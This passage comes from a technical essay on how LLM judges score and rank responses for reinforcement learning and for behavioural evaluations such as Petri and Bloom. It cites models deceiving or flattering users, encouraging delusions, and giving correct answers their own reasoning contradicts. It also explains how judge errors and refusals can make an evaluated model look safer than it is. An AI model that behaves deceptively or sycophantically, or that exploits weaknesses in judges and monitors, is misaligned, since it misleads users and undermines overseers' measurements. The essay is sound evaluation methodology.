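| Pairwise comparison | 28, or 56 in both orders | rare | position bias, if each pair has only one order |
| Joint scoring or ranking | 1 | depends on the prompt | the order of the responses |

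If joint scoring makes the judge stricter with every item in a strong group, the shift cancels out when those items are compared with each other, an advantage that joint scoring lacks in moderation. Order effects don't cancel out, as Frohmann and colleagues found when they used GPT-5.4's scores to choose training pairs.

### Ranking a group together

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used joint ranking to train a model that reasons about images. Rewarding only correct final answers led the model to increasingly give correct answers that its own reasoning contradicted, so they added a reward for good reasoning. In one version, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored each of eight attempts separately from 0 to 1. In another, it ranked all the attempts with correct answers together, with ties allowed.

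The program turns the ranking into rewards by counting wins. Each attempt gets one point for every attempt ranked below it and half a point for every tie. The program divides this total by the number of other attempts, then subtracts the group's average score. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D comes last, the scores before the subtraction are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rewards are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. If all the attempts tie, every ranking reward is zero.

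Jia and colleagues tested the trained models on 2,500 questions and counted answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning. The share was 47.4% with rewards for correct answers only, 52.3% with single-item scores and 54.7% with joint ranking. Four ways of turning ranks into rewards gave between 53.2% and 54.7%, so the choice of formula mattered little. The gain over single-item scoring is harder to attribute to ranking itself, because only the ranking prompt included the reference answer, and single-item scoring could reward wrong answers for plausible reasoning, which ranking never did.

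Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage of joint ranking to more stable rewards. They judged the same responses to 500 prompts four times and measured how much each response's reward varied. The average variance was 0.026 for single-item scores and 0.016 for joint ranking. Single-item rewards range from 0 to 1 and joint-ranking rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, but the equal width of these ranges doesn't make the variances comparable.

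One reason is that responses with wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero, so their variance is zero, and the description suggests that the average includes them. If half of the responses were wrong, as about half were on the test questions before training, the variance among the ranked responses would be 0.032, higher than for single-item scores. Another reason is that GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If the judge's score were the only reward, halving every single-item score would cut its variance from 0.026 to 0.0065 without changing the training. However, ranking spreads responses over the whole range while single-item scores bunch together, so ranking may be more stable relative to its spread than the raw figures imply.

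A fairer test would give both methods the same correct responses and count how often each method reverses the ranking of two responses between repeats. It should also shuffle the responses each time, so that the count includes the effects of presentation order.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its assessment as text and can score one response alone, or a pair or larger group together. The paper calls this "pointwise" because each response gets its own score, but scoring several responses in one prompt is batch scoring in the sense used here. Sampling several assessments and combining them improved the rewards, and for the 27-billion-parameter version this helped more than training a larger model.

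### Learning single-item scores from comparisons

Comparisons are easier to collect than calibrated ratings, but a judge that compares pairs takes a lot of compute to run during training. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences between two responses to train a judge that scores one response at a time.

For each pair, the judge scores the preferred and rejected responses four times each, always in separate prompts and after writing a critique. Training rewards each score for the preferred response if it is above the rejected response's average, and each score for the rejected response if it is below the preferred response's average. Suppose the preferred response gets 8, 7, 6 and 9, and the rejected one gets 6, 5, 8 and 5. The averages are 7.5 and 6. Training then rewards every score except the preferred response's 6, which is not above 6, and the rejected response's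 8, which is not below 7.5. For strong preferences, the scores also have to differ by a margin.

Song and colleagues compared this with other methods, using the same 21,000 pairs and the same base model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows accuracy on two sets of difficult pairs.

| Method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
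| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

On average, the single-item judge came within a point of the pairwise judge. Part of its lead over Bradley-Terry comes from the written critique, since removing the critique lowered a smaller version's average from 74.0% to 71.6%. Ties were still a weakness, occurring in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging two scores per response reduced ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced them to 0.47%. Across four benchmarks, accuracy rose from 77.2% with one score to 81.4% with eight.

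IRPM saves calls and time when it supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. For a group of eight responses, it needs 8 calls, while a pairwise method that compares each response with four others needs 32. Song and colleagues also compared IRPM with a different pairwise judge. They report that IRPM took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours in the reinforcement learning that followed.

When Song and colleagues trained such a judge using the Bradley-Terry probability itself as the reward, the scores became more and more extreme until training collapsed. That probability keeps rising as the gap between the two scores grows, so the judge gets a higher reward for widening a gap that is already in the right direction. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same drift in a judge of generated images, with preferred images moving towards the top of the scale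 and rejected ones towards the bottom. Its solution is similar to IRPM's. A score receives its reward once it is a set margin away from the other image's average, and a wider gap does not increase the reward.

A judge trained in this way gives separable scores, but they may not be comparable across prompts. IRPM's training pairs, like InstructGPT's, compare responses to the same prompt, so training on them does not directly teach the judge to make a 7 mean the same thing for a poem as for a proof. Anyone applying a threshold across prompts would still have to check the scores against human labels.

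## Rubrics and evaluations of model behaviour

Evaluations of model behaviour usually apply one threshold across many different prompts. They report how often a model deceives its users, flatters them or complies with harmful requests, measured as the share of transcripts that cross the threshold. A ranking isn't enough to calculate this share. If a judge sorts 100 transcripts from most to least deceptive, the order doesn't show whether two or sixty of them are deceptive, and one transcript will rank first even if the model was honest in all of them.

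When a behaviour is rare, the judge's errors have a large effect on the rate. If a share r of the transcripts really shows the behaviour, the judge flags a share

$$r\times\text{TPR}+(1-r)\times(1-\text{TNR}),$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real cases it flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of clean transcripts it passes. With r at 2%, a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 95%, the judge flags 6.7% of transcripts, and almost three quarters of those flags are false. If a new protocol lowers the TNR to 92%, the measured rate rises to 9.6% although the model hasn't changed.

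### One answer, many criteria

Asking narrower questions can make absolute labels steadier. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has 5,000 examples, each with its own list of criteria. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to go to hospital. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points.

The usual formula adds the points for the criteria the answer meets and divides by the rubric's total positive points. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and −4 for suggesting an unsafe dose. An answer that recommends the ambulance and suggests the dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Without the unsafe dose, it would score 0.625.

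*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* describes one call per criterion as the common set-up. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework for rubric scoring, makes a separate call for every combination of judge and criterion, so scoring one answer with three judges and ten criteria takes 30 calls. Putting all the criteria in one prompt would reduce that to three.

### Judging the criteria together

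*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measured what is lost by merging the calls. The study used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge providing rewards. This gave eight combinations of model, judge and subject. The study then compared the judges' verdicts on answers from training with the majority verdict of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so accuracy here means agreement with larger models, not with people.

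Merging the calls lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings and also made the verdicts less consistent. Repeated calls agreed less often in seven settings, and in six settings more verdicts changed when the prompt asked for a stricter or looser standard of evidence.

Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient at every position in the list, but much more so at the beginning and in the middle than near the end. Someone using this judge to report how often answers recommend seeing a doctor could get a higher rate just by moving that criterion up the list.

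The effect on the trained models was small. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's test scores when criteria were judged separately and when they were judged together, along with the share of its eight-answer groups that provided no training signal because all eight rewards were identical. For the test scores, GPT-OSS-120B graded its answers to new questions from the same collections on a scale from 0 to 1.

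| Judge and subject | Groups with identical rewards | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | 8.4% → 10.4% | 0.313 → 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 6.2% → 6.9% | 0.321 → 0.323 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 4.3% → 7.6% | 0.522 → 0.521 |

Separate calls gave better results than merged calls in 10 of 16 comparisons across both trained models and four test sets, including HealthBench. If the protocol made no difference, separate calls would do at least that well about 23% of the time. Merging the calls lowered the score by 0.008 on average. With Qwen2.5-7B as both the judge and the model in training, each protocol gave the better result in two of four comparisons.

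One likely reason for the small effect is that all eight answers to a question are scored on the same criteria in the same order, so leniency on the first criterion largely cancels out within the group. It does not cancel out in a published rate, so a protocol can be good enough for training but unsuitable for measurement.

Identical rewards also made little difference to the trained models' scores. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing a critique, 38.8% of the groups had identical rewards, compared with 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The trained models scored 0.323 and 0.321. The percentages come from the first 80 steps of a single training run, so they may not describe the other runs.

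### Ratings and critiques

The same study compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Ratings reduced ties between rewards in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though the judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four of its settings. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, ratings produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

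The accuracy figures for ratings and true-or-false verdicts aren't fully comparable, because a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% correct, while a wrong verdict gets no credit. Repeatability across calls is scored with the same partial credit, which may partly explain why ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. Ratings make sense for training, where small differences between answers are useful. To report how many answers meet a criterion, a user would have to choose a threshold for ratings but not for true-or-false verdicts.

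The researchers also varied where the judge wrote its critique. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best trained model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with Qwen2.5-3B. This order had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and in seven of eight the critique supported the verdict more often than when the critique came first. The study suggests that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

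That explanation covers only part of the result. Qwen2.5-3B writes its answer from left to right without reasoning beforehand, so a critique written after the verdict can't influence the verdict. Apart from its wording, the verdict-first prompt should therefore work like the prompt that asks for no critique. Yet the models trained with the verdict-first prompt scored 0.010 higher on average, winning seven comparisons and tying the eighth. This difference is nearly as large as the 0.012 lost with the same judge when the criteria shared a prompt. Differences of about 0.01 may therefore come from prompt wording or variation between training runs.

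A much cruder use of the rubric worked well for choosing one answer from several. The judge read one answer at a time with the whole rubric and gave it a single score from 0 to 100. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers raised the test score by 7.8 points out of 100 on average, and picking the highest-scoring of 40 raised it by 17.2. The final grader used the same rubric, so these gains show that the judge can apply a rubric, but not that the answers were better by some other standard.

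### Petri: one transcript, many dimensions

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, applies a rubric to whole conversations. A researcher supplies a short scenario, and an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls. The target model is not told that it is being tested. A judge then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, with version 3.0.

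Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a judge that receives one complete transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on every dimension in the same prompt. In one scenario, the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada. A typical result is 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being tested. Safety Research's *Scorers* describes a similar design in earlier versions of Petri, with a prompt template that has slots for the text of all the dimensions.

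Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has 38 built-in dimensions. Some of the older defaults in Safety Research's *Scorer*, such as "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention", overlap heavily. A judge that has just scored one dimension high may also score the next one high, as GPT-4 seemed to do when rating several qualities of news summaries. A user who needs the rate for one behaviour can test for this by scoring a sample of transcripts on that dimension alone.

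A single transcript can also contain several attempts at the same scenario. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a softer approach, and the target has no record of the abandoned attempt. The judge reads every attempt but gives one score per dimension for the whole audit, so the scores don't show, for example, that the target refused four times and helped once.

For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every target model. Three judges each scored all 362 transcripts once, giving 1,086 scores per model on each dimension. Anthropic cautions that the values are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many of the chosen scenarios could bring out the behaviour. Calculating a rate requires absolute labels, but a rate of 5% on these scenarios would not mean that the model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations.

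Missing scores can also bias a rate. According to Meridian Labs, since version 3.0.6, when the judge refuses to grade a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript but records no score. If judges mostly refuse the most harmful transcripts, leaving these out of the rate will make the target look safer.

### Bloom: a rate for one behaviour

Petri explores many behaviours, while Bloom measures how often a single behaviour occurs. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a description of the behaviour into many scenarios, and an auditor runs them against the target. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. For delusional sycophancy (encouraging a user's delusions), Anthropic reported elicitation rates of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer models.

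A second judge, the meta-judge, then receives the scores and summaries for the whole set and writes a report. It can describe patterns that aren't visible in any single transcript, such as which tactics worked. The scores used to calculate the rate are already fixed when it starts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, documents a similar process in its tool, which makes one call for each of 100 transcripts and then one call that receives all the results.

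Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the newer version, which runs on Petri and scores each transcript on the behaviour, the realism of the scenario and the target's awareness of being tested. The documented pipeline has no meta-judge stage after this scoring. A model writes the 1–10 rubric for each behaviour, with separate descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Keeping the old threshold of 7 would therefore count transcripts at the top of the 5–7 band as positive. Regenerating the rubric could also change what a 7 means, so a comparison between models has to use the same rubric file for all of them.

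Gupta and colleagues checked the original judge on 40 transcripts that they had scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. They had refined the prompt by studying the Claude models' mistakes, so the comparison favours those judges. When they grouped the scores into broad bands, Opus agreed best with the human scores at the two ends of the scale. This agreement matters more than the correlation for estimating a rate, but 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours are too few to establish the error rate for any one behaviour.

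Gupta and colleagues also tested whether changing the set-up affected how four Claude models ranked by bias towards themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. The last figure is too low to fit Anthropic's description of the rankings as largely consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every configuration, while the order of the other three varied.

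### When each model gets its own batches

Petri and Bloom score each transcript in a separate prompt, so one target's transcripts can't affect another's scores. With 3,000 tokens of instructions and 20,000 tokens per transcript, putting five transcripts in each prompt would cut the input by only 10%.

Shorter items are more tempting to batch, but it is risky to finish one model's answers before starting the next, as people naturally would. As a hypothetical example, suppose the true severity of model A's answers averages 4 on a ten-point scale and model B's averages 6, both with a standard deviation of 2, and a score of 7 counts as harmful. Suppose also that the judge has a contrast effect, lowering an item's score by half a point for each point that the average severity of its 24 neighbours is above 5, and raising it by half a point for each point below.

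| How the judge sees the answers | A at 7 or above | B at 7 or above | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 7% | 31% | 24 points |
| Separate batches for A and B | 11% | 23% | 12 points |
| A and B mixed at random | 7% | 31% | 24 points |
| A, B and a worse model C mixed at random | 4% | 23% | 19 points |

When the two models' answers are scored in separate batches, A's mild neighbours raise its scores by half a point and B's severe neighbours lower its scores by half a point, which halves the measured difference. Batch and model are confounded because each answer's neighbours come from the same model, so the effect of the neighbours can't be separated from the difference between the models. Scoring more answers this way would make the wrong difference look more precise. A judge that moved each score towards the severity of the neighbouring answers would instead overstate the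 difference, with rates of 4% and 40%.

Random mixing removes the confounding because it gives both models the same neighbours on average. Some noise remains, since some batches are still harsher than others by chance. In this example, shuffling the answers into new batches would change about 3% of the decisions, and a real judge would add order and slot effects.

Mixing doesn't make the absolute rates reliable either. In the last row, model C's answers average 8, and adding them lowers the measured rates for A and B even though their answers haven't changed. Mixing also doesn't correct a judge that flags fewer items in batches than one at a time, as Gemma-4-E4B did with harmful comments.

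Bloom's meta-judge has a mild form of the same problem because it reads one model's set at a time and can't compare it with another's. The rates are therefore safer than its verbal descriptions for comparing models. It still distinguished an ordinary Claude model, in which it found "some propensity", from one instructed to build emotional bonds with users, in which it found "systematic and concerning emotional bonding".

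### Small changes and long reading lists

Comparing transcripts can still help a developer tell whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the old one. Suppose both versions face the same 300 scenarios, and the average severity is 4 for the old version and 3.6 for the new one. Each version's severities have a standard deviation of 2, and the two versions' severities in the same scenario have a correlation of 0.75. The share of transcripts with a severity of 7 or above falls from 6.7% to 4.5%, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If a judge sees both transcripts for each scenario and always picks the more severe one, it picks the old version 61% of the time, which is 3.9 standard errors above 50%.

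The comparison detects the change because it also uses transcripts far below the threshold. Averaging single-item scores uses them too, and with finely graded scores the difference would be 4.9 standard errors. Comparison is therefore worth the extra calls mainly when the judge gives most transcripts the same few scores. Each pair also has to be judged in both orders, and the 61% result isn't a rate of harmful behaviour.

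Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* likewise advises Petri's users to look at differences between runs, and to re-score every run if the rubric changes. The same applies when the judge is updated to a new version. Petri can re-score saved transcripts without repeating the conversations, so re-scoring requires only new calls to the judge.

Ranking also helps people decide what to read. Anthropic has used Petri to search simulated deployments for harmful behaviour, and researchers read the transcripts before presenting any as case studies. A reviewer with time to read 20 of 362 transcripts can sort them by score and, if 50 share the top score, have a judge compare or rank those 50. A mistake in the order wastes some reading time but doesn't change any published figure. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, the reviewer also needs a separate random sample, because the sorting puts the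 worst cases at the top of the list.
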